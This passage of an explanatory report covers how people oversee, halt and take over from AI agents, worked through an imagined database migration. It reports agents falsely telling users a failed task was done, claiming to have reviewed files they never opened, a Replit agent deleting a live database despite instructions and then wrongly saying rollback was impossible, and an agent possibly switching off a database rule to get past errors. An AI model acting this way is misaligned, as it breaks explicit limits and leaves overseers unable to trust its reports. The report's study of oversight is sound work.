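How often a failed agent reports success seems to depend on the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of agents handling simulated customer-service requests, of which 1,730 failed. In airline and retail tasks, the agent told the customer that the job was done in 45 to 48 per cent of failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, it did so in 3 per cent. The telecom figure comes from one domain with 15 false reports, and Advani doesn't claim that the independent check caused the difference. Such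 a check would still be easy to try in the migration, where a program that can read the new database could confirm each batch before the agent reports it as done.

Developers can also train a model to predict when a person would want to step in. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, using records of people working with a web agent, and users rated the resulting agent 36.8 per cent more useful. A model trained on the moments when people stepped in can learn to ask at better times, but its training data has no examples of failures that people overlooked.

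### When an automatic check raises the alarm

An automatic check doesn't get bored, but it brings false alarms, and their number is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company runs 200 agent tasks a day and 10 of them fail. A check catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good runs. It raises 9 true alarms and, from the 190 good runs, 19 false ones. Only 9 of the 28 alarms, about one in three, are real. In general, if a share $p$ of runs fail, the check catches a share $h$ of failures, and it flags a share $f$ of good runs, then

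$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}.$$

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | True alarms | False alarms | Share real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 19 | 32% | 1 |
| Check catches every failure | 10 | 19 | 34% | 0 |
| Check flags only 2% of good runs | 9 | 3.8 | 70% | 1 |
| Only 2 runs in 200 fail | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8% | 0.2 |
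| Equally good, independent second check on each alarm | 8.1 | 1.9 | 81% | 1.9 |

Reducing the check's false alarms helps a great deal, but making it more sensitive hardly helps. As the agent becomes more reliable, each alarm is less likely to be real, and the supervisor gets less practice. If each of the 28 daily alarms takes ten minutes to investigate, the supervisor spends 4 hours and 40 minutes a day on them, including over three hours on runs with nothing wrong. Supervisors may well start to dismiss alarms without looking, just as users who get too many approval requests come to approve them out of habit.

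The absence of an alarm is more reliable than an alarm. Of the 172 runs the check doesn't flag, one has failed, which is 0.6 per cent compared with 5 per cent of all runs. This holds only while the check works. The false alarms help to show that it does, because with 28 alarms on a typical day, a day without any almost certainly means that the check is broken. A check that rarely fires needs some other sign that it is working, such as a message every few minutes. Bainbridge called this "alarms on alarms".

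Advani's measurements are close to the invented numbers. A simple statistical classifier was trained on the wording of earlier runs to detect false reports of success. When set to flag 20 per cent of runs, it caught 89 per cent of the false reports, and 31 per cent of its flags were correct. When set to flag 5 per cent, it caught 51 per cent, and 72 per cent of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7 per cent of the runs falsely reported success.

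Many developers would instead have a second language model read the record of a run and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several prompts. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for the classifier on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success. Advani also reports that, when each method flagged 10 per cent of runs, the classifier found 72 per cent of false successes and the best judge found 13 per cent. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the judge's figures imply that nearly half the runs it scored were false successes. By flagging one run in ten, it could have found at most about 22 per cent of them. The classifier's score also fell, to about 0.69, when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

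Both methods infer what happened from text. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system. The rule that stops the migration when the rows outnumber the customers copied is one such check. It should raise few false alarms, but it misses any failure that leaves the counts equal, such as a customer's details ending up in the wrong field.

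An alarm can trigger an automatic correction before it goes to a person. *Wink* (2026) describes automatic interventions in coding agents that misbehave. After a single intervention, 90.93 per cent of the misbehaviours did not recur in the rest of the run, and in runs that needed several interventions the figure was 79.07 per cent. A language model judged the recoveries, and an agent that stops repeating a mistake hasn't necessarily finished its task. Still, a check could try one automatic correction and call the supervisor if the problem came back. This suits a failed command better than a duplicate notice, which has already caused harm.

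### When a person notices

A person may notice problems that nobody thought to write a check for, but only while watching the agent. Three studies of how people interrupt agents in practice suggest that many people don't watch very closely.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Automatic approval of all actions also became more common with experience, rising from roughly 20 per cent of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, but acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data come from a single company's product, used mostly for programming, where users can test the results. The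 median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so users were probably often still at the keyboard. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, which is longer than Mackworth's half-hour.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that developers actively watch their agents. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely monitored an agent as it ran, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Some relied on indirect cues, such as an unusually long run or an unusual number of exchanges. One had learned to expect trouble after 30 minutes to an hour, when the agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. The researchers suspect that the developers watched so little because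 they gave agents small, quick tasks, and they say longer tasks need a separate study.

Both accounts can be true, since a user who checks on a run when it drags on will interrupt without having watched it. Claude's classification of 500,000 interruptions fits this. In 17 per cent, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In the largest group, 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 14 per cent, the user either had enough help to carry on alone or wanted to do the next step themselves, so many interruptions involve no failure. A long run is a reasonable cue to check for a stall or a loop, but run length won't reveal a false report of completion, because the agent then finishes on time or early.

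Guo and colleagues watched people working with an agent on the web. Twenty participants each did 20 tasks, half of them set by the researchers and half of their own choosing, which produced 400 recorded runs. People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing or repeated itself, when it went against a preference they hadn't stated, and when a page was too complicated for it. Some stopped it in advance to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. The researchers sorted the participants into four styles:

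- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in early and briefly, then let the agent continue.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.

The study divided only twenty people into four groups, and its tasks were short, averaging two minutes or less. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much people did, since it reports a total of 1,476 human steps but its averages per task imply about 500. The takeover group's late interventions are the most relevant to the migration. Someone who takes over a two-minute shopping search near its end loses little, but a supervisor who steps in late on the migration is left with 400 duplicates.

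Someone still has to deal with an agent's unfinished work after interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (2026), by Baumann and colleagues, rated most of the coding sessions it collected as largely successful. Among the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the two most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. This may waste only an afternoon of coding, but a migration can keep sending notices after the agent is interrupted.

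### Halting the agent step by step

Halting the migration takes five steps:

1. Tell the agent to start nothing new, then let the action under way finish or abort it. Aborting is safe if the system can undo a half-finished action.
2. Stop the background jobs and sub-agents, which are further agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work. The main agent has to stop first, or it may treat a stopped sub-agent as a failure and start a replacement.
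3. Suspend scheduled and queued effects. In the migration these are the waiting notices. Suspending the queue is better than emptying it, because the queue also shows which notices the agent had prepared but not sent.
4. Freeze the credentials, meaning the passwords and access keys the agent uses to reach other systems. This cuts off any job that the supervisor failed to find.
5. Save the state before anyone repairs anything. This includes the agent's log and conversation, its list of batches, the contents of the queue, and a copy of both databases with the time. Anything that exists only in the program's memory disappears when the program exits, so it has to be saved while the program is paused.

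The order changes if something irreversible is still happening. In the migration, the supervisor should suspend the notices first, because 50 more go out every minute and the copying can wait a little. Freezing the credentials too early can do harm, because a program that loses access halfway through a batch can't undo the batch. If the agent shares a key with other software, freezing the key stops that software too.

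Supervisors may not know that an agent has started sub-agents that also need to be stopped. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, where the instructions neither required nor prohibited sub-agents, Claude Sonnet 5 started them in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74. Claude Opus 5 appears to start them only when asked. Stopping the agent in the window where the supervisor typed the request may therefore leave sub-agents running. The controls that list and stop them have to exist before the task begins.

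The supervisor should then confirm that the halt worked by counting the rows and notices, waiting two minutes, and counting again. If the queue is still running, the number of notices will have risen by about 100. The second count should come from the mail provider, because messages it accepted before the halt may still be on their way.

### Killing the process or waiting for a boundary

The quickest way to stop a program is to kill it, which ends it wherever it is. The alternative is to pause it at a step boundary, where one piece of work is complete and the next hasn't begun. Suppose the agent moves customers in batches of 500. For each batch, it writes the rows to the new system, marks those customers on its own list as moved, and queues their notices.

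Killing the program between steps can add a second fault to the original failure and leave the list wrong for whoever does the repair. If the supervisor kills it after it has written the rows but before it has updated the list, the list shows 500 customers as not moved when they are already in the new system. Anyone who resumes from that list will copy them again and add 500 duplicates to the existing 400. If the supervisor kills it one step later, the list shows the customers as moved but their notices never reached the queue, and a person who trusts the list won't send them.

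Pausing at the batch boundary lets the program finish all three steps, so the rows, the list and the queue are consistent for that batch. It does not fix the 400 duplicates from earlier batches. If a batch takes 20 seconds, about 17 more notices go out before the boundary, or none if the supervisor has already suspended the queue.

Killing the agent is sometimes still right, because an agent stuck in a loop or waiting for a reply may never reach a boundary. The step under way may also be the harmful one. If the agent had begun deleting customers from the old system before they had reached the new one, stopping it mid-batch would be far better than letting it finish. A sensible rule is to kill the agent at once when the current step is destroying something, and otherwise to give it a fixed time, perhaps two minutes, to reach a boundary first.

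Transactions can make killing the program much safer. A transaction groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent writes each batch in one transaction, the database discards a half-written batch when the program dies. However, a transaction in the new database doesn't cover the mail provider, and it covers the agent's list only if that list is in the same database. Killing the program also doesn't necessarily cancel a command that the database has already accepted, which may still run to completion. Whoever kills the program should therefore note which batch it was working on and treat the status of those 500 customers as unknown until someone has checked them.

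## Working out what the agent has done

After a successful halt, the migration stays as the agent left it, but the supervisor doesn't know what state that is. They typed one sentence, perhaps glanced at a progress line now and then, and did none of the work. Psychologists describe someone in this position as out of the loop, meaning they lack a current picture of the task.

### What the person doing the work knows

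Bainbridge called an operator's current picture of a process "working storage". An operator who runs a plant by hand remembers the results of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw data. Manual operators came in before their shifts to build this picture.

Someone copying the customer records by hand would have working storage too. They might know that the database slows down around the nightly backup, that they have set aside a few dozen odd addresses to fix at the end, and that the current batch needs a second look before its notices go out. Neither database contains any of this. A supervisor who opens the new system finds 26,000 rows of raw data and has to work out the rest.

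Bainbridge concluded that an operator who must act quickly after a takeover can only act on minimum information. Decisions based on a wide knowledge of the plant have to wait until the operator has had time to check and think. The halt gives the migration's supervisor that time, but they may not use it. For example, they might see 400 duplicates and delete them in the first five minutes.

Researchers usually call the knowledge the supervisor is missing situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The supervisor can perceive 26,000 rows at a glance, but also needs to understand that 400 of them are repeats. The supervisor can then anticipate that an agent which takes its position from the row count would resume at customer 26,001 and skip 400 people.

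Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explain why people who only watch automation don't understand well what it has done. A person who only accepts or rejects another controller's actions scans displays much as someone monitoring would, but doesn't plan, choose or carry out anything. Kaber and Endsley argue that this lack of involvement keeps people from understanding a changing process, and so from recovering it.

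### Does more delegation make recovery worse?

If the picture comes from doing the work, people who delegate more of it should recover less well when the automation fails. To test this, researchers need a scale of delegation. Kaber and Endsley use one with ten levels, which divide four functions between person and computer. Five of the levels show the pattern:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
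|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The migration sits at supervisory control while somebody watches the log, and at full automation when they go to lunch.

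Thirty students did a simulated control task in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen and had to be eliminated before they reached it. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the experimenters returned the students to manual control for one minute at three random moments. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the students what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. Students eliminated the most boxes at the low-intermediate levels of automation, where they chose what to do and the computer carried it out. They did worse when the computer also helped to generate strategies.

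Those results describe overall performance and don't settle how people recover. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by the same researchers, appears to give a fuller account of the experiment. A later meta-analysis that included it coded it as showing almost no relation between the level of automation and recovery. It also coded awareness as rising with automation, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

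*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) reviews the same researchers' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. DOA stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while it works and make things worse when it fails. Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step up.

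| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Of the nine studies that measured recovery, five found it worse with more automation, three found essentially no relation and one found it better. In one of the five, an expert system helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure, which the experimenters attributed to the shift from active to passive processing. The averages across studies for recovery and awareness were statistically significant, though only narrowly for awareness (p = 0.049, one-tailed).

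The meta-analysis also suggests that the trouble starts when automation goes from gathering or analysing information to selecting actions. Six of the studies compared automation on either side of this boundary. The correlation with recovery in this group was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured recovery. The migration agent is well past the boundary, since it chooses the batches, their order and what to do about a timeout.

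*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task over three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the pair would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts. It missed the same six of 30 conflicts in both groups. The students who had been making the decisions resolved the missed conflicts faster. In both groups, students resolved fewer of them after reporting more workload or fatigue than was usual for them. Automation that misses one conflict in five keeps people more alert than a good agent would, so the difference between the groups might be wider in office work, though nobody has measured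 it there.

### The contrary result from a nuclear control room

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simple tasks, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect in crews of licensed nuclear operators working in a full simulator of their control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose as the automation increased. Workload and the handling of a failure showed none of the predicted changes.

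Wickens and colleagues dispute that this was a proper test, and their objections suggest how both sets of results could be right:

- The automation never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, and the procedure system went on working. A system that helps people manage faults could well improve their handling of a fault.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various plant readings were, not what the readings currently showed. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
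- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show the trade-off between routine work and failure.
- With eight crews per condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

The first two objections are the strongest. The last is weaker, because people who know the theory that automation puts them out of the loop may report it whether or not it happens. The crews' experience may also explain part of the difference. Licensed operators know the plant in detail and can use that knowledge to work out its current state, which a student with half an hour's practice cannot do.

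In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and have emergent behaviour, so researchers can't deduce performance in complex work from experiments on simple tasks. If they are right, researchers can also learn little about software agents from the nuclear result, because software agents are complex in a different way. An experiment could reconcile the two camps by keeping the licensed crews and the realistic plant, making the procedure system itself skip or misreport a step, and then asking the crews for current values.

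For an agent's supervisor, the comparison depends mainly on what has failed. In the migration the agent failed, as the automation does in the laboratory studies, and the supervisor often lacks an operator's understanding of the task. The supervisor will therefore probably start a takeover with a poor picture of the situation. The studies don't show how much delegating a little less would have improved that picture.

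### Air France 447

The 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus A330 shows how quickly someone can take the controls without understanding the situation. The plane was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published a final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. One co-pilot said within seconds that he had the controls, which was an excellent result as measured by takeover time.

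The automation had left the pilots to steer, set the thrust, avoid a stall and work out what had gone wrong. The aircraft was flying level and was in no immediate danger. The procedure for unreliable airspeed amounts to setting a known pitch and thrust and waiting. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no cockpit message reported this. The messages described consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control mode. About ten seconds later, the other co-pilot noticed that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure.

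During those first seconds the aircraft rolled to the right. The pilot flying moved the stick rapidly from side to side to correct the roll and pulled the nose up. The pitch passed ten degrees and the aircraft climbed steeply, losing speed. His colleague told him to go back down. He lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The speed on the left-hand display became valid again after about half a minute. At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously.

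A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Lowering the nose corrects this. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned a stall.

Then the warning stopped, although the stall was getting deeper. The computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the pilot later did the right thing and eased the nose down, the speed readings returned and so did the warning, which had stopped when he did the wrong thing. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, around the time the warning stopped, and had to diagnose the situation from displays that made little sense. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000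 feet a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA found causes in both training and cockpit displays. The co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or using the airspeed procedure, and crews rarely heard a stall warning in training. The cockpit had no display of the wing's angle to the air. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilot's display, disappeared and reappeared, and at times may have made the pilot's inputs seem appropriate. The BEA also thought that the surprise of the disconnection weakened the crew's cooperation and that the pilots may have confused the stall with flying too fast.

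Several of these conditions can also occur in a software takeover. An agent's last message may report a consequence, such as "batch 52 failed", while the timeouts that caused it are somewhere in the log. The person taking over may never have practised doing the task after a failure. Alerts can also stop while the problem remains, as when the supervisor freezes the credentials of a program that checks for duplicates.

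The largest difference is that the pilots could not halt the aircraft in the air, so their own inputs kept changing the evidence while they worked out what was happening, whereas a supervisor can query a halted database repeatedly and get the same answer. But the pilots had a written procedure for the failure and knew how the aircraft normally behaved. The supervisor of a one-off migration may have neither advantage, and no single display covers both databases, the notice queue and the mail provider.

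### Why to check the world before the agent's account

The agent can usually produce a fluent summary of its work, but the summary comes from the same process that failed. Reading it first also affects what a supervisor looks for. A supervisor who has read that 26,000 customers have moved will look for the other 14,000 rather than check that the 26,000 did. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened, so a confident summary is weak evidence that the work is complete.

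An agent can also be wrong about what is possible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, despite an instruction to make no changes. According to Lemkin, the agent then told him that a rollback to an earlier saved state was impossible. He later tried the rollback, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, and said that there were backups and that the agent had not had access to the right internal documentation.

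The agent correctly reported that the data was gone but mistakenly claimed that it could not be recovered. A supervisor who believed this might have spent days rebuilding the data by hand. It would have been worse if the agent had wrongly promised that a backup existed and the supervisor had deleted something as a result. Whether a rollback works depends on the database and its backups. The supervisor can find out by testing one, preferably on a copy, since a rollback also discards any good changes made since the saved state.

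The agent's account remains useful because a database can show which rows exist, but usually not why the agent wrote them or what it gave up on. The supervisor can use the account to decide where to look, then check the systems the agent acted on to find out what is true. A mail provider's log is stronger evidence that the notices were sent than the agent's statement, because the agent didn't write the log. Evidence like this is called a receipt, and somebody has to arrange for it before the task starts.

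### Five questions about the halted migration

| Question | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| What has changed in the world? | Both databases and the mail provider's log |
| What can't anyone undo? | The notices, and anything customers or staff have done since |
| What is still pending? | The notice queue, scheduled jobs, unfinished database commands |
| What did the agent try that failed? | The agent's log, compared with the database's own log |
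| Which goal was it really pursuing? | What the agent checked, and when it would have stopped |

Starting with what has changed, the supervisor compares the customer numbers in the two databases, which confirms that 25,600 customers have moved, and finds 9,000 notices in the mail provider's log. Combining the three sources gives:

| | Notified | Not notified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the new system | 9,000 | 16,600 | 25,600 |
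| Not in the new system | 0 | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Total | 9,000 | 31,000 | 40,000 |

These figures assume that every notice went to a different customer whose record had already arrived, which the counts can't show. If $x$ customers received a notice too early and $y$ of the notices were repeats, then the number of customers who have moved without being told is

$$25{,}600 - (9{,}000 - x - y) = 16{,}600 + x + y.$$

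The total is 9,000 notices whatever $x$ and $y$ are, so the supervisor has to match each customer number in the mail log with those in the new system. A short query can do this. Suppose the match confirms that $x$ and $y$ are both zero, so that the table is correct.

The counts also show that at least one batch is incomplete, because the agent moved customers 500 at a time and 25,600 is not a multiple of 500. The halt may have interrupted a batch, or the new system may have rejected some rows. The supervisor needs to know which, because a program that treats an incomplete batch as finished will skip the customers who weren't moved.

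The rows that did arrive may still be wrong. A program can compare the fields that should be identical in the two systems for all 25,600 customers. For fields that the agent had to convert, such as an address it split into parts, a person may have to check a sample. If 300 randomly chosen records are all correct, the supervisor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the records are wrong, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. One per cent is still 256 customers. The sample is more likely than not to miss a fault that affects only 50 customers, so unusual records, such as foreign addresses, are worth checking separately.

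The supervisor should next identify what nobody can undo, most obviously the 9,000 notices. If a notice invites customers to log in to the new system, some may already have corrected a phone number there. Deleting all 26,000 rows and restarting the copying would have done little harm at first, but it could now destroy those changes. The supervisor should therefore search the new system for changes made by anyone other than the agent, and check whether staff have started to use it. If a customer has edited one of two duplicate rows, the supervisor should keep the edited one. A script that always deletes the newer or older row could delete the wrong one.

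The supervisor then looks for anything that would resume if they lifted the halt. The suspended queue should hold 16,600 notices, one for each customer who has moved but has not been told. If it holds 16,100, the agent probably wrote one batch of 500 and stopped before queuing its notices, and those customers won't be notified unless somebody adds the notices. If it holds more than 16,600, some customers will receive a duplicate or premature notice once the queue resumes. The mail provider and the database may also still be processing work they accepted before the halt. Jobs that failed because the supervisor froze the credentials can start again once the credentials work.

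Finally, the supervisor needs the agent's log to learn what it tried. A write logged as "failed" because it timed out may have succeeded, so someone has to check the database. Suppose the log records 650 rows that the agent resent once each, all accepted the second time. If the 400 duplicates all come from those retries, then 400 of the original writes had succeeded and 250 had not. The new system therefore often saves a row without confirming it in time, and a person copying the remaining 14,400 customers with the same tools will run into the same problem.

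An agent may leave behind changes it made to get round an obstacle. A database rule allowing only one row per customer number would have rejected all 400 duplicates, so either nobody had set up this rule or the agent switched it off because it produced errors. If the agent switched it off, it may have changed other settings too, and the supervisor should check for those before copying anything else.

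Working out the agent's real goal takes the most judgement. The supervisor asked for 40,000 customers in the new system, but an agent that checks its progress by counting rows is in effect working towards 40,000 rows. With 400 duplicates, it would have stopped 400 customers short and reported success. What the agent measured after each batch and its stopping condition are better evidence of its goal than its stated purpose. Tang and colleagues found that misread intentions were among the most common complaints, so this is worth checking explicitly.

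Bainbridge noted that when a computer decides by methods a person can't follow, a person who disagrees with it can't trace its decisions back to see how far they do agree. In the migration, tracing back means finding the last decision that the supervisor would have made too. They might agree with the division into batches and the choice to copy before notifying, but disagree with resending rows without checking whether the first copy had arrived. The work that doesn't depend on the resending can probably stay, and the rest needs checking. Sometimes the supervisor will trace the problem to their own instruction. "Notify each customer when their record has moved" leaves unclear whether the agent should wait until someone has verified the record, so an agent that didn't wait may have followed the instruction exactly.

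With these answers, the supervisor can start making the kind of predictions that Bainbridge's operators carried in their heads. Removing the duplicates should leave 25,600 rows and 25,600 customer numbers, and send no notices. Releasing the queue should take about five and a half hours and notify nobody twice. The supervisor can test the first prediction on a copy of the database before changing the real one. If the copy ends up with 25,597 customer numbers, the repair has deleted three customers' only records, and either the script or the supervisor's understanding of the duplicates is wrong.

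## What the agent must record and which controls it must offer

The migration's supervisor had to reconstruct the state of the task from two databases, a mail log and the agent's own log. Most of that work would have been unnecessary if the agent had kept a suitable record as it went. The much simpler case of an operator taking over a single control loop from an automatic controller gives a good idea of what the record must contain.

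### Taking over a control loop without a jump

Suppose a controller keeps a tank at a set temperature by adjusting a steam valve. To take over, an operator needs the target temperature, the current reading and a way to move the valve. The operator also needs the controller's accumulated internal state, which is easy to overlook. In a proportional-integral controller, this state is a single number. The controller calculates its output as

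$$\text{output} = K e + I,$$

where $e$ is the error (the target minus the reading), $K$ is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error, and $I$ is the stored term. While an error lasts, the controller keeps adding a small multiple of it to the stored term. With a gain of 2, an error of 5 degrees and a stored term of 50, the output is 2 × 5 + 50 = 60, so the valve is 60 per cent open.

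The stored term adds up the tank's past temperature errors. Once the temperature reaches the target, the error is zero and the stored term alone sets the valve, so it has to settle at the opening that replaces the heat the tank loses. An operator can see the temperature and the target but usually not the stored term. If the operator switches to manual control and starts with the valve at 40 per cent, the valve drops by 20 points, and a tank that was already 5 degrees too cold gets less steam.

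Engineers avoid the jump with bumpless transfer. When the operator switches to manual, the valve stays at 60 and the operator adjusts it from there. When the operator switches back, the controller must recalculate its stored term, because the operator may have moved the valve. The process control consultant McMillan explains in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* that the stored term should equal the manual output minus the gain times the error. If the operator left the valve at 60 and the error is still 5, the stored term is 60 − 2 × 5 = 50, and the controller continues at 60. If the operator moved the valve to 40 and the error is still 5, the stored term is 30 and the controller starts at 40. With the old stored term of 50, the valve would jump back to 60.

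*04.03 PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a university course page, shows how to program a controller to take over smoothly from a person. The controller keeps running while the person has control, adjusting its stored term so that its output matches the person's setting. It is then ready to take over at any moment, though the page adds that the process should be at or near a steady state when control switches. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a similar feature in an industrial controller.

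The parts of the loop have rough counterparts in the migration:

| Control loop | Migration |
|---|---|
| Target | All 40,000 customers copied, each notified once after their record moves |
| Current reading | Both databases, the notice queue and the mail provider's log |
| Valve | The tools and permissions for changing those systems |
| Stored term | Which writes timed out, what the agent tried, what it decided and why |
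| Steady state | The boundary between two batches |
| Jump | A customer gets a second notice, or nobody copies their record |

This is only an analogy, because an engineer can recalculate a controller's stored term from the valve position and the error, but no formula recovers an agent's reasons from the rows it wrote. The agent has to record its reasons while it works. A smooth transfer also depends on the current position being a good place to start, which it may not be after a failure. A person who continues exactly where the migration agent stopped keeps its 400 duplicates.

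### What a missing record costs

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much extra effort it takes to continue an interrupted task without a record of what happened before. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in public software projects that automatic tests can check, and had an agent start each one. They interrupted it after its first change to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the last of these points, which gave 181 interruption points in total. At each point, they froze the files and gave them to a successor, another agent that had to finish the task, with one of four kinds of record:

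- The files and the original task description, with no further record.
- A complete log of the original agent's commands, edits and results.
- A free-form summary of that log.
- Notes with fixed fields, such as the changed files, the latest test and its result, the remaining uncertainty and a recommended next action.

Three models served as successors, for a total of 181 × 4 × 3 = 2,172 runs. The table shows the median number of events (the successor's actions and the results it received) and the share of tasks solved.

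| Successor | Files only | Complete log | Summary | Fixed-field notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 41, 52.5% | 53, 51.4% | 55, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 21, 49.2% | 33, 44.2% | 39, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% solved | 73, 49.2% | 123, 43.6% | 125, 44.8% |

Every kind of record reduced the successor's effort, cutting events by 20 to 59 per cent and text processed by 42 to 63 per cent. The share of tasks solved also rose in every comparison, but by only 1 to 15 percentage points. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains from the summary and the notes could be due to chance.

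A missing record did the most harm after a failed test. With only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 events there, compared with 93 to 101 at the other points. The files show the latest change but not which test failed or why the original agent responded as it did. With the complete log, Devstral's share of solved tasks after a failed test rose from 19.4 to 38.7 per cent, though with 31 interruption points that is only six more tasks. Gemma solved two fewer tasks with a summary than with no record.

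Some of the summary's benefit came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 points, the original agent had already solved the task. Devstral spoiled 14 of these solutions when it had only the files, and one when it had a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with a summary. A supervisor without a record could make the same mistake by redoing batches that were already correct.

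The complete log reduced effort the most, but it is long. The median opening prompt was about 87,000 characters with the log, 10,000 with the fixed-field notes and 7,200 with no record. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, a person would need an hour to read the prompt with the log and seven minutes to read the one with the notes.

Short notes can leave out important details. In one task, the fixed-field notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while successors with the log or the summary succeeded. In another task, only the successor with the notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. Some successors also relied too heavily on the original agent's interpretation, although they had been instructed to treat the record as history and check it.

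The savings in effort held up when KC and Budathoki repeated some of the runs and when they tried each of the three models as the original agent. However, all the tasks were programming problems with automatic tests, the models were small and ran on the researchers' own machines, and the effort figures don't include writing the notes.

A structured record also helps more than the last part of a log. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models performed when given either the end of a log or a structured record of the same length. In 217 of its 300 programming tasks, the full log mentioned at least one relevant file but the last part mentioned none. With the structured record, all six models found more of the relevant code. On 739 invented tasks that tested whether a model kept to earlier decisions and didn't repeat finished work,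 five of the six scored higher on average with the record, while Kimi K2 fell from 82.8 to 79.5 out of 100. Every model did better still with the complete history, but even then they met all the requirements in only 42 to 58 per cent of tasks. A supervisor who scrolls to the end of the log to see what went wrong probably misses relevant information too.

### Whether the results apply to people

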